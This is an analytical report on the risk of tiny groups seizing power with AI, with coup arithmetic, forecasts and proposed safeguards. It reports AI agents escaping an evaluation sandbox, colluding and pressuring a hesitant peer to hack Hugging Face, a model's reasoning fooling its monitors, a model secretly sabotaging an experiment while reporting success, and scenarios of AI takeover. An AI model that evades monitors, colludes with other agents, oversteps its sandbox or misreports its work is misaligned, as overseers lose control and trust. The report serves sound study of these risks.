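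Suppose a general asks for a duty roster for troops around a parliament. Anthropic's questions about process and secrecy might lead Claude to ask why he needs it. A model following the Model Spec would have to recognise the request as part of an attack on civic life to refuse it. Both approaches depend on the model detecting the plot, which is difficult because most of the work of a coup looks like ordinary logistics, such as routes, fuel and catering. Separate copies of a model that each see one part of the plan often cannot compare notes, as human planners might.

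There is little public evidence on whether models would refuse a real order to help carry out a coup, but tests involving other rules give reason for caution. In an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises, Anthropic mentions that Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. Anthropic also recreated features of the incidents as a test. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did better, but a soldier who broke the law 30 percent of the time would not be considered reliable. That comparison is a little unfair, because the exercises told the models to attack something.

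Each company writes its own document and can change it without anyone else's approval. Executives could also train a different model for themselves without changing the published text. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company has others for specialised uses that don't fully fit it. Powerful customers can press for changes, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. When a developer releases the trained model itself, known as an *open-weight* model, anyone with a copy can retrain it to follow other rules.

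### Whether the few would be in control

Even if the seven people from the port scenario overcame all these difficulties and owned AI systems trained to obey them, they might not be in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires accurate information about the world, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts that work towards the same goals. The seven could still set goals, but they would depend on AI systems for everything else.

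A leader can check only a tiny part of what AI systems do. Suppose ten people direct AI that makes a million decisions a day, and each person reviews 50 of them at random. Together they review 500, or 0.05 percent. If the AI makes 100 decisions that they would have forbidden, the chance that they find any of them is about 5 percent (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰). If a ministry of 10,000 officials made the million decisions instead, with each official handling 100, a person would have looked at every one.

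They could have another AI system choose which decisions to show them, as Anthropic does. This greatly improves the odds if the second system is reliable, but the first may be able to persuade it. Anthropic tested whether a new set of monitors would have caught its security incidents. The monitors would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning, which insisted that everything was a simulation, convinced them too.

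Concentration also makes deception easier by reducing the number of people an AI system has to convince. To mislead a cabinet, a general staff and several newspapers, a system would have to keep its story consistent for thousands of people who talk to one another. If power were held by ten leaders who all read AI summaries, it would have to convince only those ten, and AI already persuades people better than expert debaters do in text conversations. Impersonation is also easier when one person can command an army, because an impostor has to imitate only that person.

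Even a model with no plans of its own might tell a ruler what he wanted to hear, if it had learned to please its user. Dictators have always had this problem with frightened subordinates. An honest AI adviser could be an improvement, since it has no family to protect, but the ruler would have difficulty knowing whether his adviser was honest. Asking a rival company's model, or testing the adviser on questions he could already answer, would help with ordinary errors. For hard questions he would need human experts to check the work, and would then depend on a few people who could bargain with him, like the twelve engineers in the earlier example.

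An AI adviser might also resist without saying so. Anthropic found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a simulation of work at an AI company, secretly undermined an experiment that it objected to. It let the work appear successful and admitted what it had done only when questioned directly. This may encourage people who hope that AI would frustrate a tyrant, but an elected government would find the same behaviour just as hard to detect.

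### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 it became clear that AI agents could stray far from their developer's intentions. OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test whether its models could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

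Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the evaluation scored their answers. They had misunderstood the scoring, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort did not improve their results. OpenAI described the agents as taking "dangerous actions that no human directed".

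Several people had seen parts of the problem earlier. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The leaders handling the outage did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

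The agents did little to restrain one another. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help their peers. One agent objected in its reasoning to doing unauthorised harm to a real company and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which OpenAI cites as an example of how agents could manipulate one another. In Seoul, soldiers who hesitated gave the legislature time to vote, but in this attack the group made hesitation less likely to matter.

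These incidents are limited evidence about a coup. The agents were trying to pass a test and showed no interest in governing anyone. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the evaluation, and the attack was led by an internal model that it never meant to release. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they said it had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. In Anthropic's four incidents, each model worked alone and never tried to hide what it had done. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that know most about controlling AI agents, and Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

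A would-be ruler would probably have less expertise than OpenAI, and couldn't invite outside investigators to review his plan. In the earlier coordination game, joining a coup made sense only if its chance of success was above 75 percent. Suppose a plotter thinks the rest of his plan has an 85 percent chance of working, and his AI systems have an independent 85 percent chance of doing what he means. His overall chance is then about 72 percent, which is too low to justify attempting the coup. The systems might also expose him by attacking a target he didn't choose.

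This should deter a careful plotter, but it offers little protection from a careless one. He may not know how unreliable his systems are, especially if they are advising him. A government's own AI defences could be unreliable for the same reasons. Even if his attempt fails, machines that nobody fully controls may kill people. If it succeeds, he may not hold power for long. Davidson and colleagues think a coup carried out with secretly misaligned AI might work at first, until the AI took power itself.

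Ordering AI systems to stop might not work either. The attack on Hugging Face slowed on 12 July, largely because many of the agents' runs had ended and the search had found little of use. OpenAI had not yet worked out that its own agents were responsible.

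## How likely such concentration is and whether it would last

nonplus sets aside the danger that AI will disobey its owners, and asks how likely it is that a tiny group ends up in control of everything.

### A forecast of 23 percent

The post is dated 26 November 2026 and links to a version in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation where Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar work. It gives a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people will take control, provided that *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly everything, arrives this century and obeys its owners. Anyone who doubts either condition should put the overall chance of this kind of outcome lower. For example, someone who gives superintelligence a 70 percent chance of arriving this century, and reliable control a 50 percent chance if it does, would get about 8 percent (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.23).

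The 23 percent estimate rests mostly on personal judgement. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model, but the model's inputs are also gut estimates about smaller questions. Splitting a question up this way can expose bad reasoning, but it adds no evidence. If a route to power had four steps, each with a 70 percent chance of succeeding if the earlier ones did, the whole route would have a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴). At 60 percent per step the chance would fall to 13 percent, and at 80 percent it would rise to 41 percent. Two sensible people could easily differ by that much about each step. Past cases can't settle the question either, because no group this small has ever controlled the whole world. The wide ranges nonplus gives therefore seem right.

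The ranking of the routes may be more useful than the total. nonplus thinks that presidents, prime ministers and dictators account for most of the danger. Two routes have the largest shares: in one, an autocracy gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the other, a democracy's elected leader teams up with a top AI company. The routes for company leaders add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

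Events in 2026 support that reasoning. In June the US government needed no soldiers to cut off access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. To comply, Anthropic shut them off for every customer until the government lifted the order on 30 June, as the political scientist Seva Gunitsky recounts in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026).

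A government that can stop a company can also take it over. Commenting on Cotra's essay about companies overpowering nations, a reader called nonplus thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the president's officials deciding whom the AI obeys and when anyone else can use it. Dario Amodei told CBS that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, and that he would prefer joint oversight by several elected governments (quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*). This answer suits him because he runs an AI company, but it is consistent with nonplus's view.

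The ranking depends on whether the government notices in time and can manage without the company. Ukraine's army could see what Starlink's owner was doing but had no replacement for the service.

### Turning months into years

Cotra thinks a whole country could end up in that position. Defenders already use AI to find flaws in software before someone else's AI exploits them, and she expects them to use it against fraud, propaganda and drones too. If one company's AI became far better than everyone else's, no other system could protect people from it. Her example is that we might have to rely "entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude".

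A company could get that far ahead from a small lead if AI sped up its research. Suppose company A is four months ahead of company B, and A progresses ten times as fast once its AI systems take over its research. By the time B reaches the same point four months later, A has made what would have been 40 months of progress at the old pace. For comparison, 40 months before December 2026 was August 2023, when GPT-4 was the best model the public could use.

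B is still only four months behind, so if it speeds up as much as A did, it will reach each level of capability four months after A. A would therefore have about four months to use weapons, hacking tools or plans that nobody else could match. That may be enough to break into an enemy's computers, but is very little time to build factories or an army of robots. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes a Google DeepMind paper's point that AI well beyond human level would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can confidently predict where progress will level off.

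The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | A's lead when B automates its research, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Research doesn't speed up | 4 |
| A works ten times faster and B doesn't | 40 |
| As above, but AI can't shorten half of A's research time | about 7 |
| A works ten times faster, and B buys access to AI that makes it five times faster | 8 |

The third row covers research that involves waiting. AI researchers run experiments on scarce chips, so a faster researcher may only spend longer waiting for results. If waiting takes half the time, doing the other half ten times faster makes the whole only 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times faster. In the last row, A sells good AI to its rival. B then needs only 0.8 months to reach the point where A automated its research, and A makes eight months of progress in that time. Exclusive access matters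 so much because it stops rivals from using a company's best models to speed up their own research.

People in the industry expect a lead of about this size. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now writes AI scenarios, asked about a hundred people at a talk, roughly 40 percent of whom worked at frontier AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its research. The typical answer was three months, and they expected the company to give up only a third of that lead to develop more safely, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). At ten times the speed, the remaining two months would amount to 20 months of progress. A show of hands is weak evidence, but the people who work at frontier companies know more than most about how their employers behave.

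### How close the developers are

The leading companies have repeatedly caught up with one another. In spring 2026, however, the economics writer Noah Smith saw Anthropic and OpenAI pulling away, while Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up. He had earlier wondered whether AI would be a low-margin business like airlines, and the economist Jason Furman had called the frontier "fiercely competitive". In *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, Smith thought cybersecurity might make the business more profitable for the leaders. He reasoned that a bank whose attackers use the best model can't settle for a weaker one, so the leaders could charge a great deal and spend the money on getting further ahead.

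By late November Google was back among the leaders. thezvi reported that Anthropic's Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and that Google was also producing new proofs. In early December *AI #197* called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and said it was more intelligent but in many ways less useful than its predecessor. The writer still did most of his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

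These comparisons cover models that customers can use, but Cotra's argument is about a lead in the models that companies use internally, which outsiders know little about.

Open-weight models also matter because nobody can switch off a copy that someone else already has. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That was over a year ago, and the gap may have widened. *AI #197* assumes that closed American models have a large lead and calls that lead a protection against some of AI's more frightening new abilities, but a lead that protects people from criminals also gives power to whoever has it.

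Theft could erase a lead in AI within a day. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano says that if a company built very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system, or the methods for building it, would leak or be stolen. Theft by another state would make it harder for one company to dominate, but if that state were an autocracy, the theft could open one of nonplus's two largest routes.

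### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The lead argument depends on a large speed-up in AI progress. Christiano expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two, as it begins to automate AI research the way it has already begun to automate mathematics. If nobody slows down, he sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year. In the same interview, he and Patel discussed why revenue growth is slowing even though METR, which measures what AI systems can do, says that progress has doubled.

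AI progress can speed up even if AI isn't doing the research. In Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), James Tillman credits much of the recent speed-up to *test-time scaling*, which means using more computing power on each problem after training. Early reasoning models benefited from extra computing power only up to roughly the most they had used on a problem in training. A model that had used at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning in training, for example, gave no better answer with a million. Some newer models keep improving well beyond that point. Tillman thinks companies began to master this only in the last year, and perhaps only in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where partial progress is easy to recognise.

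On Tillman's account, some of the recent gains came from using more computing power for each answer. Those gains don't lead to further gains by themselves, and they should slow when the money or the chips run out. But a company can also use the extra computing power to find better ways to train AI, which Tillman considers the most important use, so the two explanations overlap. If he is right, whoever owns the most chips has an advantage. Dangerous abilities are also easier to miss, because a tester with an ordinary budget won't see what the model can do with a thousand times more.

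Companies' own reports don't settle the question. Anthropic's Claude writes most of the company's code, but code is only one part of research, and as the third row of the table shows, the other parts can delay the whole process. People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 experiment by METR, sixteen experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Today's systems are far better, so the result is weak evidence about them, but it is a good reason to want measurements rather than impressions. According to *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested measuring how well each new base model predicts text. This measure leaves out the extra computing that a model uses while it reasons, so it could help to separate better training from bigger spending.

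A tenfold speed-up in research is still a guess. A doubling is more plausible and would turn a four-month lead into an eight-month one, which might be decisive in hacking but not in much else.

### Slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think even very capable AI will change society slowly, and they expect its largest economic effects to take decades. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products, and people adopting those products. Adoption happens only as fast as organisations change their habits, rules and training. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned whole factories around them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous.

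If they are right, a president can't replace his ministries with software within one term, and everyone else has time to notice. China offers some support for this. An AI system there called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement or favouring relatives. People often have a say in whether a system meant to control them is installed. Gunitsky describes how the officials Zero Trust monitored objected to it, and how local governments began to withdraw it in 2019.

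Some governments want to move much faster. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years, and Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. Such announcements are easy to make, but a ruler constrained by few courts or unions faces fewer of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, which is another reason to take the autocratic route seriously.

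Slow adoption of AI gives less protection against a group that needs only a few organisations to adopt it. To seize a capital, plotters would need automation in some military units and perhaps in communications, but not in hospitals, schools or tax offices. A company that secretly used superintelligence to break into other people's weapons would hardly need other organisations to adopt AI at all.

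Uneven adoption could even help a ruler, because a president can order his staff to use a new system immediately, while a court or parliament may take years to buy one. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) describes a better possibility, in which cheap AI lets ordinary citizens check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. This would strengthen voters, as long as the ruler and his allies don't run the assistants that do the checking.

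### What usually ends a regime

80,000 Hours expects concentrated power to reinforce itself, because the people who hold it could use their AI advantage to keep it. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* suggests that the resulting states could be more stable and more totalitarian than any before them. Rulers have always sought *entrenchment*, which means making their own removal unlikely, but so far something has always ended their rule.

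*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only once they have no realistic means of regaining their influence. Showing that AI makes the decisions is therefore not enough to call a loss of power permanent. The paper is about humanity as a whole, but the same test works for a population under 25 rulers. Their loss of power would be permanent only if there were no realistic chance of the regime ending in any of the ways regimes can end.

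Regimes usually survive the death of their ruler. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and the regime continued in 92 percent of cases. Policy does change, however. Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death. AI could prevent such changes. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that a ruler could leave behind AI systems with a detailed record of his aims, keep copies in many places so that errors could be corrected, and have the systems enforce those aims indefinitely. This would require AI that keeps the same aims through every repair and upgrade, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

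Defection by insiders is the greatest danger to a dictator. The political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16.

Dictators have usually protected themselves by choosing loyal officials over able ones, and have governed badly as a result. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier think AI offers a way around this trade-off, since software can watch officials closely or replace them. But a small staff has to build, maintain and retrain the software, and the ruler can't judge their work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes chose new ones. In a mutiny, the engineers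 could help the rebels by delaying alerts for a few hours or letting a recognition system fail, and the ruler might never know why the software failed.

Russia already treats computer specialists carefully. When they began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and cheaper mortgages. It had to keep the whole profession happy because it couldn't know which few it would need. Many autocracies will also have to depend on foreigners. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the large data centre that the Emirates are building in Abu Dhabi, so American law will apply to the companies that run it.

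All of this assumes that AI can't maintain itself. A prominent AI researcher told Gunitsky that it soon would, in which case the engineers would lose their bargaining power too. People disagree about defection mostly because they disagree about whether AI will be able to maintain itself.

*Revolt.* Uprisings tend to succeed when security forces won't shoot. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany. Security forces had prepared to stop them but didn't, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. A regime armed with machines that obey orders wouldn't face such refusals, and it could use AI surveillance to find the organisers before a march began. Revolt is probably the cause of a regime's fall that AI would weaken most. Small groups could still sabotage power lines and data centres, which an automated regime would depend on more than any earlier regime did.

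A ruler with an automated economy could survive poverty that would have brought down his predecessors, because he wouldn't need healthy or willing workers. But he would be more exposed to other shortages, such as of computer chips. Chips wear out, and at present no country makes the most advanced ones without foreign machines and materials. AI might plan an economy better than Soviet officials did, unless it had learned to give the ruler misleadingly good reports.

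*Foreign defeat.* In 1979, foreign armies ended the rule of Idi Amin in Uganda and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. AI doesn't remove this danger to a regime while other powerful states exist, and a rival with better AI would increase it. The danger might disappear if one country dominated the others. Forethought has discussed one such scenario with Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack, in which SpaceX's Starship rocket gives the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, which it uses to lock rivals out of space. Rivals could respond by jamming, hacking or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it.

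If a regime has a 5 percent chance of falling each year, it lasts 20 years on average and has a 0.6 percent chance of lasting a century. If coups made up 68 percent of that risk and AI prevented all of them, the annual chance would fall to 1.6 percent. The regime would then last about 62 years on average and have a 20 percent chance of lasting a century, but its chance of lasting a thousand years would still be about one in ten million. Svolik's figures are for leaders, and regimes often outlive them, so the real numbers would differ. But any fixed annual risk, however small, eventually ends a regime. Near-permanent rule would require the risk to keep falling towards zero, and it is hard to see how that could happen while the rulers have foreign rivals or quarrel with one another.

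This gives some reason to doubt that extreme concentration would last forever, but less reason to doubt that it would last a human lifetime. Even a regime that lasted 62 years could decide who owns the technology and resources that later generations depend on.

### Whose values would count

Even if a few rulers were kind and competent, some people would object to them deciding for everyone, partly because it would be unfair and partly because a small group will probably miss something important. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people should avoid locking in the world's values too early, because every generation has held some moral views that later ones found appalling. In 1700, few powerful people opposed slavery. If 25 powerful people had been able to settle the question permanently, they would very probably have kept slavery, and the small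 religious groups that began the campaign against it would have had no chance to persuade anyone.

Numbers matter here because good ideas can be rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 has an insight that would make the future much better, along with the will to act on it. Suppose also that one in a million would use great power to wreck everything, and that nobody could stop them. If chance alone decides who holds power, the odds look like this:

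| People who hold power | At least one has the insight | None is a wrecker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25% | almost 100% | 0.25% |
| 6,000 | 45% | 99% | 45% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 37% | 37% |

The rates are invented, and different rates would greatly change the best number. If others could restrain a wrecker, as police and armies usually do, the last row would look much better. The first row probably looks better than it should, because people who seize power together tend to come from the same company, party or family and to think alike.

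Larger groups can also pay for things that nobody would pay for alone. Each ruler might value a dollar spent on some shared cause at a thousandth of a dollar spent on himself. An agreement in which everyone gives a dollar would then benefit each of them only if more than a thousand people took part, so a group of twenty-five rulers would keep their money.

Dispersed power also has drawbacks, and the table includes only one of them. When there are more independent rulers, more of them can start a war, refuse to join an agreement or race ahead with a dangerous technology while the others hold back. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and each has to worry about the other eight. A single world government could in principle forbid such weapons, and people who fear that AI will make mass killing easy have a serious reason to want an authority strong enough to prevent it. But that authority could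 answer to millions of voters, rather than consist of 25 people, and still enforce a ban.

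## Measures to prevent it

An authority strong enough to ban dangerous weapons will stay answerable to voters only if its leaders can't switch off the safeguards that bind them. That is hard to arrange because heads of government often control the agencies that would enforce a safeguard, and most of the risk in nonplus's forecast involves a head of government.

| Measure | Who would enforce it | Who could remove it | Does it exist in December 2026? |
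|---|---|---|---|
| Several people approve grave orders | Software that rejects other orders, backed by law | Whoever appoints the approvers or updates the software | For payments and nuclear launch crews, not for autonomous forces |
| A cap on the military AI one person directs | Armed forces and legislature | The president, unless it is a law | Apparently not |
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Developers, government buyers, courts | A developer that retrains the model, or a buyer that changes supplier | Only in developers' own rules |
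| Several suppliers of military AI | The defence ministry | The defence ministry | By choice, not as a general rule |
| Equal access for legislatures and courts | The legislature, through laws and budgets | A legislative majority, or an executive that obstructs | Hardly |
| Selling every model used internally | A regulator with outside inspectors | The legislature or the regulator | No |
| Audits and disclosure | Auditors, boards, regulators | The company, where no law requires them | Partly, and mostly voluntary |
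| Whistleblower protection | Courts | The legislature | In California and the European Union, among others |

Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. They still expect the protections to help, because many people who might seize power would do so only if an easy opportunity came up. They also think some protections are hard for one side to remove alone, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company.

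Events since then have weakened that last argument. The Pentagon couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms by itself, but it could exclude the company and sign with a competitor. A contractual limit works only while the customer needs that particular supplier or every other supplier insists on the same limit.

### Several approvals for grave orders

Weapons could be designed to accept a grave order only when enough key-holders have signed it. Davidson and colleagues suggest this for large groups of autonomous weapons, with more signatures for larger changes of objective and possibly a court that can veto unlawful orders. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, protects the master key to that system in a similar way. It keeps the key in secure hardware, and at least three of seven trusted people must take part before anyone can use it.

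Suppose an order needs approval from at least three of five officials, and each has a 20 percent chance of approving an illegal one. If they decide independently, an illegal order goes through about 6 percent of the time. A lawful order that each official is 95 percent likely to approve goes through 99.9 percent of the time, so the rule rarely blocks lawful orders.

The result depends on who appoints the five officials. A president who can dismiss anyone who refuses will find three willing officials after trying about 15 people on average. In South Korea, five senior officers from different commands took part in the president's plan, so requiring more signatures from the same hierarchy might not have stopped him. The rule is much stronger if a court or the opposition in the legislature appoints some of the approvers. It also has to cover software updates, because otherwise one engineer with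 the right permissions could reduce the number of required signatures to one.

The armed forces could also keep the ordinary chain of command and put each small group of machines under a different junior officer. The earlier calculation assumed a 1 percent chance that any given person refuses or warns someone, so with two drone operators the chance of at least one objection was 2 percent. With fifty officers controlling ten drones each, it would rise to about 40 percent. The armed forces would lose some of the labour savings, so a general might want to drop the safeguard.

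Davidson and colleagues more tentatively propose that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave any uprising to human soldiers. Soldiers can hesitate, as mattered in Seoul. They also want a remote off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation. This switch, too, would need several key-holders, because one person holding it alone could disable the government's defenders during a coup.

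The strongest military objection to requiring three signatures before using force is that nobody can collect them when a missile is thirty seconds away. An exception for defending a ship or base against incoming fire seems reasonable, provided that it doesn't also allow force against a crowd outside a parliament.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

Approval rules keep people involved in an order. Another approach is to design AI systems to resist some of the orders that people would resist. *Law-Following AI* (O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in sensitive jobs, especially in government, should be loyal to whoever directs them only within the law, refusing both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out legal ones. The article contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when getting caught would hurt their boss.

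*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) notes in its review of the proposal that the principle comes from the ordinary law of agency. Employees who commit a crime on a manager's orders are still responsible for it, so they have a reason to refuse. Software can't go to prison, so replacing employees with software removes that incentive.

In government work, punishment after an illegal act is a weak substitute for an AI agent that refuses to commit it. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, an AI prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner some medicine, and going without it permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, but he can't sue an AI agent because the statute covers only a "person". The staff who withheld the medicine aren't liable either, since the AI deceived them, and in some states the government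 itself is immune. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that officials may also expect pardons.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law bar an AI agent from certain government jobs until it has been shown to follow the law. Courts could also cancel decisions made by agents that don't follow the law, and government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a certificate. A more distant idea is to design AI chips that run only certified agents. That would be hard to evade, but it would give whoever issues the certificates a great deal of power.

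Even an AI agent that is good at legal reasoning would make many mistakes. Suppose it receives 1,000 orders, ten of them illegal, and judges legality correctly 95 percent of the time. It will block nine or ten of the illegal orders and about 50 lawful ones. Officials who see five wrong refusals for every right one will soon ask for an override, which a plotter could use to force illegal orders through.

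### Who decides what the law is

The difficulty is greater in a constitutional crisis, because the people giving the orders also claim that the orders are legal. The US executive branch has its own system for settling such questions, and *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* describes the president as "the Supreme Court for the executive branch." An order that President Trump signed in February 2025 bars executive branch employees from presenting a view of the law as the government's position if it contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. An AI agent that followed this rule faithfully would in practice obey the president, even if it were called law-following.

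The Institute for Law & AI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* warns of AI that acts as a "cognitive proxy" for the president, applying his preferences to decisions at every level. Today those preferences reach a benefits office through many layers of people who may misunderstand or soften them. This process is partly inefficient, and elected presidents have reason to resent it, but it also slows unlawful instructions.

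An agent could instead predict what a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to the way US federal judges estimate how a state's highest court would rule on state law. The agent would have to ignore the chance of a bribed judge or a presidential pardon. The method fails for the many rules on the executive branch that never reach a court, including some on the use of force. The article also leaves open whether Congress may order the president's AI to reject his reading of the law.

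Letting the agent rely on its own reading of the law is risky too, since it might reach a strange conclusion and act on it a million times. Someone also has to decide whether it interprets statutes by their literal words or by their purpose. Davidson and colleagues considered a committee whose interpretations all AI systems would follow, but noted that the committee could then stage a coup itself. Machines trained to defer completely to a supreme court would obey it even if it declared itself the government, whereas soldiers would ignore such a declaration.

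O'Keefe and colleagues see a smaller version of the same danger when a single trial judge's ruling changes the behaviour of every AI agent in the country. They suggest sending such disputes to a panel of trial judges drawn at random from around the country. This seems the best of these answers, because nobody can pick the judges in advance. But the panel would have to work within hours. South Korea's martial law lasted about six hours, and courts rarely hear a case that fast.

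Law-following AI also does not protect against people who change the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The police had already arrested Communist deputies, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber during the vote. An AI system that checked only the vote count might have accepted the act as valid. It might have rejected the act if it had also considered how the government obtained the votes, but that requires the kind of political judgement that makes people uneasy about letting machines interpret the law at all.

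Existing laws also have gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that lawmakers wrote them for people, and that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at enormous speed or scale. One example is the bulk purchase of location data, which worried Amodei.

Despite these problems, the proposal would be useful against crude orders. Most coups involve arresting legislators or occupying their building, which is obviously illegal. Legality is harder to judge earlier, when a leader is still collecting emergency powers that a court might uphold.

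### Spreading capability

Buying military AI from several companies limits the damage that any one of them can do. In the earlier example of a ten-unit army, a coup needed six units. If no supplier's software runs more than three, a supplier that plants a secret loyalty in its software can't control enough units for a coup alone. Davidson and colleagues add that the suppliers must not all use the same AI to design their products, a condition that buyers could easily overlook. Three drone makers whose engineers rely on one company's coding model could all ship software with the same hidden flaw.

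Buying from several suppliers does not protect against AI systems that are openly designed to obey one person. If three companies each build drones that obey every order from the president, the president controls all three fleets.

Legislatures and courts could also have AI of their own. For strategy and general office work, Davidson and colleagues want outsiders such as auditors and legislators from several parties to have the same quality of access as the head of state. An opposition legislator could then ask a model of equal skill what a vague emergency bill would permit. They don't want everyone to have everything, and recommend different degrees of sharing:

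| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Strategy and persuasion | The public where possible, otherwise many independent groups |
| Hacking | First the people who defend critical systems, with several parties watching how they use it |
| AI research | A company's employees and its auditors |
| Weapons design | Few people, overseen by several government bodies |

In practice, the US Congress has trouble getting even ordinary information. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that President Trump directed federal contractors to notify and work with the White House on congressional requests about their work. A contractor that builds military AI would therefore have to tell the president's staff what legislators were asking about it.

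Cotra's simpler rule for preventing exclusive access would require a company to offer for sale any model it uses internally. In the earlier calculation, a rival's access to good AI cut the leader's advantage from 40 months of progress to eight.

A company could get around the rule by charging a billion dollars for access, or by selling the model with so little computing power per question that buyers never saw its full ability. It could also keep the unrestricted version for itself and sell one that refuses to do AI research. A regulator would need to check the price, computing limits and refusals as well as the model's name. Another danger is that anyone could buy a model that is excellent at breaking into computers. The rule does encourage caution here, because a company that thinks its newest model is too dangerous to sell would have to stop using it too.

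Cotra would also require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to adopt internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive to secretly train a model to do otherwise. Both of her rules need an outside inspector, because otherwise nobody outside the company would know which models were running in its data centres.

### Audits, records and people who talk

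An effective audit rule would give auditors the right to see a model's training data, which is the best place to look for a hidden loyalty, along with the training code and the history of changes to that code. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that companies divide the stages of training among separate teams and record a digital fingerprint of the finished model. Anyone who later recomputes the fingerprint can tell whether somebody has altered the model since then, but a match doesn't show that the model was free of hidden loyalties when the fingerprint was recorded.

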